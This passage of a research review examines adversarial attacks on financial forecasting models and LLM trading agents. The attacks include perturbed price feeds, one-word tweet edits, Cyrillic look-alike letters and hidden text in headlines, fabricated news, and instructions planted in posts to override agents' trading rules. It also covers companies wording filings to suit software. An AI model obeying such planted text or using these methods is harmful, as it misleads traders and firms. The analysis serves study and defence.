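If c and d are both 1 and the attacker wants the forecast to rise, a slope of −1 gives a loss of 2.72, a slope of 0 gives 1, and a slope of 1 gives 0.37. The loss keeps shrinking as the forecast slopes more steeply upward. The software lowers the loss by changing the input prices in small steps, without moving any price by more than a set percentage of the share's median price. The "general" attack measures the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, while the "least-squares" attack uses the slope of the line that best fits all the points.

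| Attack, with a limit of 2% | Slope between end points, cents a day | Slope of best-fit line, cents a day | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.2 | $2.15 |
| Standard attack that maximises error | 3.5 | 2.4 | $3.38 |
| General, upward | 6.8 | 2.8 | $2.26 |
| General, downward | 0.0 | 1.8 | $2.23 |
| Least-squares, upward | 5.4 | 5.0 | $2.49 |
| Least-squares, downward | 1.6 | −0.5 | $2.71 |

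The standard attack raised the error by more than half but barely changed the trend. The general upward attack doubled the slope between the end points and raised the error by only 5%, so a firm that monitors its model's average error might not notice it. With a limit of 0.5%, each upward attack still increased the slope it targeted by about a third.

Luszczynski measured these slopes on a series of about 200 days, made by joining overlapping 20-day forecasts. A trader deciding whether to buy would look at the latest forecast, and the study doesn't report how much the attack changes the slope of a typical single forecast. The 2% limit is also about 100 times the average change in the patterns that Nehemya and colleagues used, and a daily closing price that is off by 2% would be noticeable when compared with any second source.

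Both slope attacks need full access to the model, and Luszczynski tested them on only one kind of model. Luszczynski suggests that malware in the firm's forecasting software could provide this access. But an intruder who can rewrite that software could replace the forecast directly, without having to disguise changes to the input data.

### Pretrained models

Full access is easier to get when a firm uses a public model. Several developers have released models trained on large collections of data from many fields, which can forecast a new series without further training. Anyone can download Google's TimesFM or Amazon's Chronos, so an attacker can prepare a perturbation on an exact copy, provided the firm hasn't retrained the model on its own data. Kronos, another public model, was trained on more than 12 billion financial price records.

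Even a private model may be open to attack by someone who can query it. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* describes an attack that uses only a model's answers to queries, without access to its internals, to find small changes to the input data that make its forecasts worse. These changes significantly reduced the accuracy of several language models that forecast time series. The attack only works if the attacker can query the same model as the victim.

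Recent studies of pretrained models have mostly looked at fields other than share trading. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six such models using data from several fields, but not finance. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) covers TimesFM, TimeGPT and TimeLLM in energy forecasting, where false readings from electricity meters could lead an operator to make bad decisions in the power market. This is fairly close to share trading because someone buys or sells based on the forecast. However, unlike a share price, which has many independent copies, a meter reading often has none.

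It is also unclear how many firms would trade on these models. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations, which reached cautious conclusions. One compared several pretrained models with simple baselines on the returns of individual shares and found small gains in a few cases. Another found that pretrained models didn't beat simple methods of forecasting volatility for 5,000 Chinese shares. If a model has no advantage over simple methods, an attack can't remove one, but it could still push a firm that trusts the model into trades that suit the attacker.

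### Systems that learn when to trade

Some trading systems learn by trial and error which action to take, without forecasting prices. Faghan and colleagues attacked two such systems. Each uses a neural network to estimate the future reward from every available action, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

The simpler system used one-minute prices from the Russian stock market and could buy one share, sell one share or wait. The other system came from TensorTrade, an open-source package that some people use for real trading. It started with $10,000 and ten bitcoins, read three technical indicators every hour, and chose among 181 actions, which combined buying or selling with different trade sizes and exit rules.

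One attack delayed the newest data by one step. This requires no calculation and no knowledge of the model. Every value is genuine, so a filter for abnormal prices would find nothing. Checking the time stamps might expose the delay, unless the attacker alters those too.

In the other attacks, Faghan and colleagues used full knowledge of the network to change the newest record. For the simpler system, they tried changes of 0.01% to 0.1% of the price and kept the record consistent, so that the closing price, for instance, stayed between the high and the low. An attempt succeeded if the system chose a different action. They succeeded in 280 of 286 attempts when they attacked about 1% of the minutes, and in 66% of 31,779 attempts when they attacked every minute.

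TensorTrade was much harder to redirect. Faghan and colleagues counted a success only if the system switched between buying, selling and waiting, and the same method succeeded in 6 of 242 attempts. Some of the changes were not especially small. In one successful case, the method moved an indicator that compares two moving averages from 1.15 to 1.83. It also altered the three indicators separately, although all three are calculated from the same prices. There may be no series of false prices that would produce the altered combination, so someone who controls only the price feed might not be able to reproduce even these few successes.

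### One wrong price on one day

Most studies measure the effect on the forecast but not on the trades that follow. *The Ephemeral Threat* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2025) traces the effect of a single false price through a complete trading system. *SAMLAF*, Apruzzese and Rizvani's summary of the project, describes a system in which an LSTM predicts the next day's prices for 38 shares. In a 666-day simulation on real market data, the system increased its starting capital by 25%.

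The attacker has no access to the model but can slightly change the price of one share on one day, in a way meant to look like a transmission error. Apruzzese and Rizvani repeated the simulation with the false price on each of the 666 days and tried changes of several sizes. More than 60% of the changes lowered the final return, while the others left it the same or raised it. In the example they show, the false price barely changed the LSTM's predictions, and the system still made a profit, though a smaller one.

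The trading rule helps to explain how this can happen. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026), a later study that extends the system to read headlines, gives the calculation:

expected change = (tomorrow's forecast price − today's price) / today's price

The system buys if the expected change in price is above a threshold, sells short if it is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the threshold is 0.5%, a share costs $100 today, and the forecast for tomorrow is $100.51. The expected change is 0.51%, so the system buys. If the feed gives today's price as $100.05 and the forecast stays the same, the expected change falls to 0.46% and the system doesn't buy. A false price can therefore cancel a trade without changing the forecast, because the system also compares the forecast with that price.

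The cancelled trade then affects later ones. If the system would have spent $100,000 on the share, it now has that much more cash. The next day it may make a purchase it would otherwise have had to skip, and the day after that it holds different shares and has a different amount to invest. The false price also stays in the LSTM's 50 days of input data, so it can change further decisions until it drops out or someone corrects it. Two copies of the system that received prices five cents apart on one day can have quite different portfolios a year later.

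This makes the outcome hard for the attacker to predict. The firm misses a $5,000 gain if the share that the system failed to buy rises by 5%, but avoids a $5,000 loss if it falls by 5%. The same uncertainty applies to every later trade that the attack changes. To choose the right day and false price, the attacker would have to know how prices will move over the following months and how the system will respond.

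A rate of 60% is only moderately above the roughly 50% we might expect if the diversions were pure luck. Some of the excess may come from starting with a profitable system. A system that gained 25% probably made some lucky trades as well as good forecasts, and an arbitrary diversion is more likely to spoil a lucky run than to improve it. The tests also overlap heavily, since they all replay the same two years with the same shares.

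The attacker in this study doesn't tailor the false price to the model, so an accidental error of the same size on the same day would do just as much harm. Such errors presumably already occur in real data feeds. The experiment is stronger evidence that small data errors can change a trading system's returns than that an attacker could reliably exploit them.

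## How can edited headlines and false posts mislead models that read text?

Anyone with an account can post on the websites and social networks that trading software reads, whereas altering a firm's price feed takes a break-in or a dishonest broker. However, text is harder to change in small steps. An attacker can raise a price by a cent, but the smallest change to a sentence is a different character or word, and a badly chosen word looks odd or alters the meaning.

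### One changed word in a copied tweet

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day. Their attacker can repost someone else's tweet with a single word changed but can't edit the original, so the model reads both versions. In one example, someone tweeted that the mining company BHP was splitting off some assets, with details to be "filled in" on Tuesday. A copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" changed the model's prediction from a rise to a fall.

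The attack software has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a synonym. With 20 tweets of 15 words and ten synonyms for each word, there are 3,000 possible changes, and the number grows quickly if the attacker may change several words. The main method in the study avoids testing them one by one:

1. It gives every tweet, word and synonym a weight between 0 and 1, so that the model temporarily reads a mixture of all the candidates.
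2. It calculates how the model's error responds to each weight, and adjusts the weights to increase the error.
3. After up to ten rounds, it keeps the tweet, word and synonym with the largest weights and drops the rest.

A second method tries tweets and words in turn and keeps whichever raises the error most. Both need full access to the model. The success rates below are the share of correct forecasts that became wrong after the attacker added one tweet with one changed word:

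| Model | Random change | Main method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Xie and colleagues put the accuracy of the best models of this kind at about 60%. At that accuracy, an attack with a 16.8% success rate would make about ten of every 60 correct forecasts wrong. Random changes also made some correct forecasts wrong, especially in FinLSTM. Part of the effect may come from repetition, since a copy gives the original tweet's content extra weight. Changing more words or tweets helped the attack only a little. The attack worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original, presumably because the original could no longer offset it, but an ordinary user can't replace someone else's tweet.

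The researchers also simulated an investor who bought every share that Stocknet predicted would rise and sold it a day later. After about two years, $10,000 had shrunk to roughly $7,500 without an attack and to $4,300 with one. The attack targeted only correct forecasts, which nobody could identify without knowing the next day's prices. A real attacker would sometimes turn a wrong forecast into a right one, which would reduce the damage.

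Some of the substitute words were poor. The software changed "Buy" to "unsettled" in one tweet and "moment" to "playday" in another, because it chose synonyms by a numerical measure of how similarly people use two words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, aim for more natural text with a method called ChameleonAttack. It first searches the numerical space in which a language model represents words, including points between words, and then turns the result into a fluent sentence. Every real word is also a point in that space, so the strongest possible attack there is at least as strong as any that uses only real words, but some of its effect may be lost when it is turned into a sentence.

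ChameleonAttack had a success rate of 93.4% on financial language models such as FinBERT, which labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral. The tests used benchmarks such as Financial PhraseBank, a collection of sentences from financial news, so success presumably means that the model mislabelled a sentence. One mislabelled sentence may not affect a trade if the system reads dozens of others that day. FinBERT is a natural target because it is, according to *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026), the most widely deployed sentiment model made for finance. That study examines the reverse problem, in which someone rewords a sentence to invert its meaning and the model may not change its label.

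### Look-alike letters and invisible text

An attacker who knows nothing about a model's internals can exploit the difference between what a person sees on a page and what a program reads. Rizvani and colleagues tested two such tricks in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, the study that added headlines to their price-based trading system. The new system trades ten large American shares with $1 million of starting capital. A language model matches each headline to a company and scores it from −1 for bad news to 1 for good news. The system averages each day's scores, averages again over seven days, and combines the result with its price forecast:

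signal = w₁ × expected price change + w₂ × seven-day news score

The weights w₁ and w₂ sum to 1. The trading rule is the same as before, except that this signal replaces the expected price change. In a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, reading headlines raised the cumulative return from 7.9% to 19.22%.

One trick replaces letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. Computers store the Latin and Cyrillic letters as different characters, so the language model may not recognise the name, in which case the headline doesn't count towards that company's score. With FinBERT, this happened to 99.1% of 6,012 headlines. The other trick adds a phrase about losses and layoffs, hidden from human readers by formatting. It reversed FinBERT's score for 65.6% of headlines.

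The attacker alters one company's headlines on one day, but the effect lasts longer because the news score is a seven-day average. On 1 August 2024, for example, the hidden phrase lowered the average score of nine Nvidia headlines from 0.50 to −0.89. Each day makes up a seventh of the news score, so the score was about 0.2 lower for a week.

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the simulation for every company and every day with news, making one alteration each time. The Cyrillic letters reduced the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and the hidden phrase by 3.18, or about $37,000 and $32,000 on an investment of $1 million. In the worst case, applying either trick to Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the return by 17.7 points, to 1.5%. But hiding Nvidia's name the next day raised the return by 4.58 points. Rizvani and colleagues describe these in their summary as changes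 in annual returns, but they cover the full 14 months.

These losses are surprisingly large, given that reading all the headlines about ten companies for 14 months added 11.3 points to the return, and hiding one company's headlines for one day removed about a third of that. A day's headlines can hardly be worth so much, so most of the loss must come from later trades that change as a result, as it did when a false price cancelled a purchase. The best and worst cases both fell in the first month of the simulation, when a changed trade had the most time to affect later ones.

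With the Cyrillic letters, the average change regardless of direction was 4.46 points, which implies that total losses were about ten times total gains. As with the single false price, some of the imbalance may come from disturbing a lucky run. A technical fault that dropped the same headlines would do the same damage, so the averages measure how sensitive this simulated portfolio is to missing news, as well as what an attacker can do to it.

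### Differences among language models

Rizvani and colleagues then replaced FinBERT with nine other language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Like FinBERT, FinLLaMA and FinGPT are made for finance, while the rest are general models from OpenAI and Google. The last two columns give the average change in the final return regardless of direction, so they don't correspond to the average losses above.

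| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched correctly, before and after Cyrillic letters | Scores reversed by hidden phrase | Change in return, Cyrillic letters | Change in return, hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 91%, 11% | 85% | 3.9 points | 4.0 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90%, 1% | 66% | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93%, 13% | 84% | 4.0 points | 4.1 points |
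| o3 | 16.8% | 97%, 88% | 40% | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95%, 46% | 86% | 2.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 4o | 16.3% | 95%, 36% | 45% | 2.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 94%, 36% | 81% | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 4o-mini | 15.9% | 89%, 14% | 46% | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 95%, 50% | 43% | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 91%, 12% | 86% | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |

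The three financial models were among the easiest to fool. Rizvani and colleagues credit o3's resistance to its reasoning, which let it recognise the Cyrillic characters and correct for them. But o3 Pro, a version that spends longer reasoning, lost about half its accuracy, so reasoning can't fully explain o3's resistance.

Two details call for caution. For 4o and 4o-mini, the hidden phrase reversed almost half the scores but barely changed the average score. The reversals must have gone in both directions about equally, although a phrase about losses and layoffs should mostly lower scores. Also, for every model except FinBERT, the reported share of days on which the Cyrillic letters affected the trading system equals the model's drop in matching accuracy to within rounding. Separate simulations would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the researchers may have derived one set of figures from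 the other.

### What practitioners said

The attacker still needs a way to alter a headline, perhaps by being a dishonest editor or breaking into a publisher's website. Rizvani and colleagues checked four popular web-scraping programs and found that three passed on hidden text and none replaced look-alike letters.

They also surveyed people who work in financial technology. They invited 83 people in September 2025, and 27 responded, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. Nineteen said that using AI to judge the sentiment of news or to make news-driven trades was at least "somewhat common" in their industry, and seven of these said "very common". Nine said they used AI to score news sentiment or planned to. Fifteen considered it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine considered it very realistic.

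The respondents were a small, self-selected group, and the first question was about the industry rather than their own firms. Sixteen respondents said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news their industry uses. This makes the attack look less likely, since Rizvani and colleagues think tampering inside such a provider is unlikely. Firms that collect headlines directly from websites are easier to attack.

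### False reports that anyone can read

An attacker can also publish something false, as hackers did from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests how trading agents respond when the attacker can only post in public. The agent is a single request to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives prices, technical indicators, its current position and the news, and returns a decision to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

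The researchers collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. They added a short text to the news and compared the agent's decision with its decision on the same data without the text. They counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a successful attack. In 150 further runs without added text, the decision never changed, so the model's randomness doesn't explain the results.

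| Added text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected facts to decide on | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about market mood | 50.7% |
| All fabricated information | 61.7% |
| Instructions to the model | 13.8% |

The instructions in the last row were meant, for example, to make the agent ignore its trading rules. A quarter of them were meant to make it misuse tools it didn't have, and without those the rate is 16.2%. Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's task, which is to act on news. A false report only has to look like news, while a planted instruction has to override that task. They didn't test harmless text of similar length, so some of the 62% may come from adding any text at all.

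Two false reports changed the decision in every run on all 15 shares. One announced that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Selling would be sensible if either report were true, so the agent's mistake was treating them as true.

The attacks' success also varied with what the agent had planned to do. Invented indicators changed 91% of planned holds but only 12% of planned purchases, which the agent's real indicators already supported. False event reports changed 69% of planned holds and all planned purchases. The holds and purchases involved different stocks, however, so other differences between the companies may contribute. Success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon.

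In a second experiment, the researchers made up news about 22 kinds of event, such as a takeover or a regulator's investigation. The false news changed 543 of 990 decisions, and 87% of the changes went in the intended direction. Good news tended to work better than bad. A false report of strong earnings succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 22% for one of weak earnings, probably because the agent usually held no shares to sell.

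In a test on three shares, a single false report still succeeded every time when mixed with as many as 240 other headlines. But those headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the false report. In a real market, a company would soon deny a false report that its chief executive was under arrest.

### How much the wording matters

Wang and Saxena conclude that the form of a false report matters more than its content. When they removed either the named source or the urgent wording from a false report of a chief executive's arrest, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Presenting claims as unconfirmed reduced the success rate by 60 to 80%.

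The fall to 0% comes from one report about one share, with five runs for each wording. The agent gives nearly the same answer each time, so five runs provide little more evidence than one. Some deletions also removed information, such as the mention of "federal investigators" and of a "trading halt", which a reader can check. A report without such details is weaker evidence, and a careful person might ignore it too. The experiment shows that a few words can decide a trade, but one report is not enough to support a general rule about form and content.

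Labelling also mattered. The main experiment marked each false item as adversarial, which a real attacker would not do. The researchers later tested four models on 12 of the most effective items, unmarked and placed at the top of the news. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had ignored every marked item, changed 46% of its decisions, and the other three models changed 60 to 72%. The items' new position may account for part of the difference between the marked and unmarked results.

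### Edited articles and teams of agents

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) alters genuine articles instead of inventing events. The software changes a detail such as a number, date, cause or the direction of a trend, and can then rewrite the article in a different style. It keeps the result only if one language model rates it as close to the original and another doesn't flag it as false.

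The software also learns which types of edit work. It picks each type with a probability proportional to 1 + α × h, where h is the number of decisions that type has changed so far and α is a constant. If α is 0.5, the software is three times as likely to pick a type that has changed four decisions as one that has changed none.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 60 days of Bitcoin data from March and April 2023, adding new false items every day. False items made up 69% of the news that the trading agent retrieved. On 16 of the 60 days, the agent's decision differed from the one it made in a run without the attack. But the attack went beyond posting false news, because the attacker's software also had access to the agent's past decisions and returns, and added instructions to the agent's own prompt that encouraged biases such as overconfidence. Without those instructions, the decision differed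 on 14 days.

The attack lowered the agent's return only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three rival methods, which changed 9 to 13 decisions, raised the return to between 39.86% and 52.73%. With so few trades on one volatile asset, the return is a poor measure of how harmful an attack is.

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system built on GPT-4.1 that divides the work among several agents: analysts summarise the data, researchers debate, a trader proposes an action and a risk manager makes the final decision. The test covered Bitcoin and shares in four large American companies on 61 trading days in early 2026. The attacker replaced one in ten news articles with a false one to make the system buy or sell. Excluding days when the system would have chosen the attacker's action anyway, it sold on 21.8% of the days when the attacker wanted a sale and bought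 on 19.1% of the days when the attacker wanted a purchase. Raising the share of false articles to 80% increased the success rate for purchases only to 30.6%.

Instructions planted in one in ten social media posts were at least as effective, with rates of 29.8% for sales and 24.0% for purchases. The rate for instructions in Wang and Saxena's study was low by contrast. The results may differ because these instructions reached an analyst that summarises posts, and the later agents received only its conclusions. An instruction to recommend selling could then reach the trader as ordinary analysis.

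### Why the success rates can't be compared directly

| Study | What the attacker adds | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | One copied tweet with one word changed | A correct forecast becomes wrong | 12–20% |
| Wang and Saxena | One piece of fabricated information | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues, on Bitcoin | False articles every day and changes to the agent's prompt | Any change in the action | 27% |
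| Na and colleagues | False text in a tenth of the news articles | The attacker's chosen action, on days when the system would have done something else | 19–22% |

Suppose an attacker wants an agent to sell, and a false report makes it hold instead of buying as planned. Wang and Saxena would count this as a success, but Na and colleagues would not. The success rate also depends on which days are counted. The 19.1% rate for purchases represents about 35 successes on 183 eligible days, and those successes make up 11% of all 305 combinations of asset and day.

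The Bitcoin agent also keeps earlier news and decisions in memory. Once an attack has changed one trade, the agent holds a different position, and that alone may change its later decisions. Wang and Saxena compared each decision separately, so in their comparison one changed decision couldn't affect later ones.

Some of the changes may be due to chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites an experiment in which leading models gave repeatable results on identical inputs only 50 to 96% of the time. When Na and colleagues repeated part of their own study, the success rates typically varied by about 4.5 percentage points. The 150 unaltered runs in Wang and Saxena's study measured how often a decision would have changed without an attack, which Na and colleagues' repeated runs don't show.

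A higher success rate does not mean a larger loss. In the test by Na and colleagues, a $100,000 portfolio gained an average of $4 per attempt with false news and lost an average of $30 per attempt with planted instructions. The typical successful attack of either kind did not change the portfolio's final value, because a decision to sell has no effect when the portfolio doesn't hold the asset and can't sell short.

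### How closely the test agents resemble real ones

Individual investors gained access to trading agents in 2026. According to Wang and Saxena, the American broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced agents. In its announcement, Interactive Brokers calls its service "controlled by the client", which suggests that customers may still have to approve trades. It's unclear how many people let an agent trade without checking its orders.

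Like these products, the test agents use a language model that reads prices and news and proposes an order. But a customer can connect a much more capable model than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. In a smaller test of five strong attacks, Wang and Saxena changed 45% of GPT-5's decisions, compared with 65% of GPT-4o-mini's. The report of the chief executive's arrest did not change GPT-5's decisions to hold, but it often stopped GPT-5 from buying.

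Wang and Saxena justify their choice of a small model by its cost and speed, arguing that news loses its value within minutes. But their agent uses daily prices, and its simulated trades execute at the next market opening, so it has hours to consult a slower model or look for a second report.

Delivery also differs, because the researchers put the false text directly into the agent's input, whereas a real post has to appear in a source that the agent reads. An agent that uses only a paid news service would never receive a post from an unknown account, but one that searches the web might find it, along with a denial or more copies of the same falsehood.

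The simulated profits and losses are also uncertain. Ren and colleagues report that trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51 to 62% in periods after the models' training data ended. A model may remember how prices moved in earlier periods. In a public trial with real money, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives, and most lost money.

Wang and Saxena warn that one false post could push thousands of agents into the same trade at once. Their test with four models gives this some support, because the same unmarked items changed many of each model's decisions. Other evidence is mixed. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did, but also another study in which models largely copied any analyst rating in a report, even a fake one. Nobody has tested which tendency is stronger in a live market.

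### Is a false report a small change?

A false report can change the meaning of the news while adding very little text. The two that always succeeded are about 30 words long, and such an item can be one among hundreds. In attacks on images, the altered picture still looks the same to a person, so the model's answer is wrong by that person's standard. Similarly, a person reads the same headline as before when an attacker uses look-alike letters or hidden phrases, and a well-chosen synonym barely changes the meaning. A false report of an arrest is different, because a person who believed it might well sell too. It is more like an invented salary on a loan application, where the model's decision may be reasonable for the data it received.

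Some attacks combine a small edit with a false claim. Changing "rose" to "fell" in a genuine article alters only a few characters but reverses the meaning. The arrest report in Wang and Saxena's wording test was false throughout, but a small change in how they presented it determined whether the agent acted.

Altered characters and false claims call for different checks. Software can find a Cyrillic letter in an English company name by examining the text, but it needs a second source to check a report that police have arrested an executive, because a true report might use the same words. Even real news may have no second source in the first minutes after it breaks.

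## Can a company shape its filings to suit the software that reads them?

The content of a company's annual and quarterly reports comes from the company itself, which chooses the words and makes many of the estimates behind the figures. American public companies submit these reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in its online database, EDGAR. Forgeries by outsiders are rare. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) mentions one example, a false takeover offer for Avon in 2015.

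### From a filing to model inputs

Figures are the easiest part of a filing for software to use. Under a rule the SEC phased in between 2009 and 2011, companies attach a machine-readable tag to each figure in their financial statements. A program can find net profit or total debt by its tag, then combine these figures into ratios.

The simplest way to turn text into a number is to count words. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) describes the "bag of words" method, which reduces a document to word counts and ignores the order of the words. A program can then calculate what share of the words are negative. Researchers had long used a general list of negative words from Harvard, but almost three-quarters of those words, including "liability", aren't usually negative in finance. Loughran and McDonald therefore made a list for financial documents, which became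 the standard for such software.

Newer models such as FinBERT score whole sentences. A large language model can also read the full report and write a summary, which an analyst or another model then uses.

A company can easily work out how an edit will affect a word count because the finance list is public, which gives the company the same advantage as a white-box attacker. "Declined" is on the list, so changing "revenue declined by 4%" to "revenue was 4% lower" removes one negative word and leaves the fact unchanged. The average filing has 1.63 listed words per 100, and a quarter of filings have more than 1.98. In a report of 20,000 words, replacing 70 listed words would bring the rate down from 1.98 to the average.

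### What changed after the finance list appeared

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, tested whether companies shape their filings to suit software. They first used EDGAR's logs, which record the internet address behind each download, to estimate which filings software was likely to read. They counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for trading by computer, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

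The researchers estimated how much machine readership a company could expect for each new filing from machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Companies that could expect more machine readership published filings that were easier for software to process, for instance with tables that a program can separate from the text. Downloads by people were not related to the format in this way. This kind of adaptation is harmless, and the SEC's tagging rule has the same purpose.

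The study's main test concerns tone. It estimates the following relationship, leaving out 2011 itself:

negative words = β₁ × (machine downloads × after 2011) + β₂ × machine downloads + other factors

Here β₂ is the relationship between machine readership and negative wording before the list's publication, and β₁ is how much that relationship changed afterwards. The download measure is logarithmic, so one standard deviation corresponds to about six times as many downloads. After 2011, companies with readership one standard deviation higher used 0.09 to 0.11 fewer listed words per 100, beyond any earlier difference. In a 20,000-word report, that is about 20 fewer listed words, compared with an average of 326.

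Use of the Harvard words did not fall in the same way, and in one version of the test it rose slightly. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that companies replaced words on the new list with synonyms that only the old list counts as negative.

### How far the evidence supports a causal reading

The main argument that the list caused the change rests on timing. Companies with many machine downloads and those with few followed similar trends in their use of finance-list words relative to Harvard words before 2011, then diverged. A general shift to cheerful prose should have reduced both kinds of word. The reduction was also larger among companies with growing needs for outside finance and smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits. This pattern is consistent with managers weighing the benefits of a better tone against the risk of being sued for it.

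The publication date is a less clear dividing line, however, because Loughran and McDonald had already put their paper online in 2009. Cao and colleagues argue that the publication year was close to random, since finance papers take an unpredictable time to reach print. That helps only if companies learned of the list at about the time it was printed. Citations of the paper rose from 10 before 2011 to 243 by 2013, which gives some support to the idea that they did.

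Machine downloads are also higher for large, volatile and heavily traded companies, which may have recovered from the financial crisis differently from the rest. Several of the words that declined most, such as "restatement", "restructuring" and "closure", name events, and a company that closes fewer plants will use "closure" less often. The result held when the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, but those controls don't cover other kinds of bad news.

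Cao and colleagues also use a measure of readership based on the share of people with information technology degrees in the states where a company's investors have their headquarters. This measure is harder to fault because a company can hardly influence it. But the data begin in 2011, so they can't show how wording changed when the list appeared.

The researchers used this measure to study the 2018 release of BERT, the Google language model on which FinBERT is based. After the release, companies whose investors probably had more AI skills reduced their share of negative sentences more than other companies did. This is weaker evidence than the first test because it covers only one year after the release, 2019, and because the version of FinBERT that scored the sentences dates from 2020, so companies could not have checked their drafts against it.

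The study gives good evidence that companies with more machine readers cut their use of the listed words by more once the list was well known, but it can't show why any particular company did so. The effect on investors is also uncertain. The word count became a worse predictor of share returns after 2011, possibly because companies had learned to game it, but published predictors also often weaken because more traders use them.

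### A tenth of a cent

Companies have less choice over the numbers in a filing than over the words, but a small change in a number can matter a lot near a threshold. American companies report earnings per share (EPS), their profit divided by the number of shares, in whole cents. Suppose a company with 100 million shares makes a quarterly profit of $20.4 million. Its EPS is 20.4 cents, which it reports as 20. Another $100,000 of profit, an increase of about 0.5%, would bring EPS to 20.5 cents, which rounds to 21, so the reported figure would rise by 5%.

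If analysts expected 21 cents on average, the extra $100,000 also turns a miss into a match. The input to a model that uses the difference between reported and expected EPS would change from −1 cent to zero, while the input to a model that uses the tagged profit figure would rise by only 0.5%. Software can also divide profit by the number of shares to recover the missing decimal, so this tactic may work less well on software than on a person who reads the headline figure.

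Researchers used the same division to look for strategic rounding. If companies didn't adjust their profits, each digit should appear in the first unreported decimal place about 10% of the time. *Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) found too few fours. A later version of the study covered 951,612 quarterly reports from 1980 to 2013, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. The digit 4 appeared only 8.5% of the time, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated*.

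Losses help test whether the pattern is just a quirk of arithmetic, which wouldn't change direction with companies' incentives. A company with a loss of 20.5 cents a share would like to round it down. The *Online Appendix for "Quadrophobia"* shows that the pattern reverses in loss-making quarters, when the digits 1 to 4 are too common and 5 to 9 too rare.

The appendix also examines how companies find the extra profit. Fours were rarer in quarters with higher working-capital accruals, the accounting entries companies make for short-term items, such as unpaid customer bills, before the cash moves. The researchers found no such link with changes in real activity, such as cuts to research spending. A company has little time between calculating its EPS and announcing it, and it can change an accounting estimate faster than a research budget.

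In the published version of *Quadrophobia*, Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022) found that a company's history of avoiding fours predicts later restatements, SEC enforcement and shareholder lawsuits. But such a history can't identify an offender by itself. In the appendix, a company counts as avoiding fours if it had none in four profitable quarters, which would happen by chance 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A longer record is stronger evidence. The consultancy AlixPartners recounts that the computer maker Dell had no fours between its 1988 stock market listing and 2006. The probability of that happening by chance over about 70 quarters is roughly one in 1,600. Dell later restated several years of results and settled SEC charges that it had used hidden reserves to meet its earnings targets.

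### The SEC's cases

In 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC had asked at least ten companies about adjustments that may have raised their EPS. According to AlixPartners, the newspaper's sources said that many people at the agency had read the rounding study and that SEC economists had replicated parts of it.

The SEC (2020) announced the first two settlements from its EPS Initiative in September 2020. Interface, a carpet manufacturer, paid $5 million over accounting adjustments it couldn't support, many of them made when internal forecasts showed it would probably miss analysts' estimates. Fulton Financial, a bank, paid $1.5 million. It had kept a $1.3 million allowance against possible losses on its books in a quarter when it beat the estimates anyway, as Bloomberg Law explains. This understated that quarter's profit and let Fulton reverse the allowance in the next quarter,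 which added a cent to EPS and prevented a miss.

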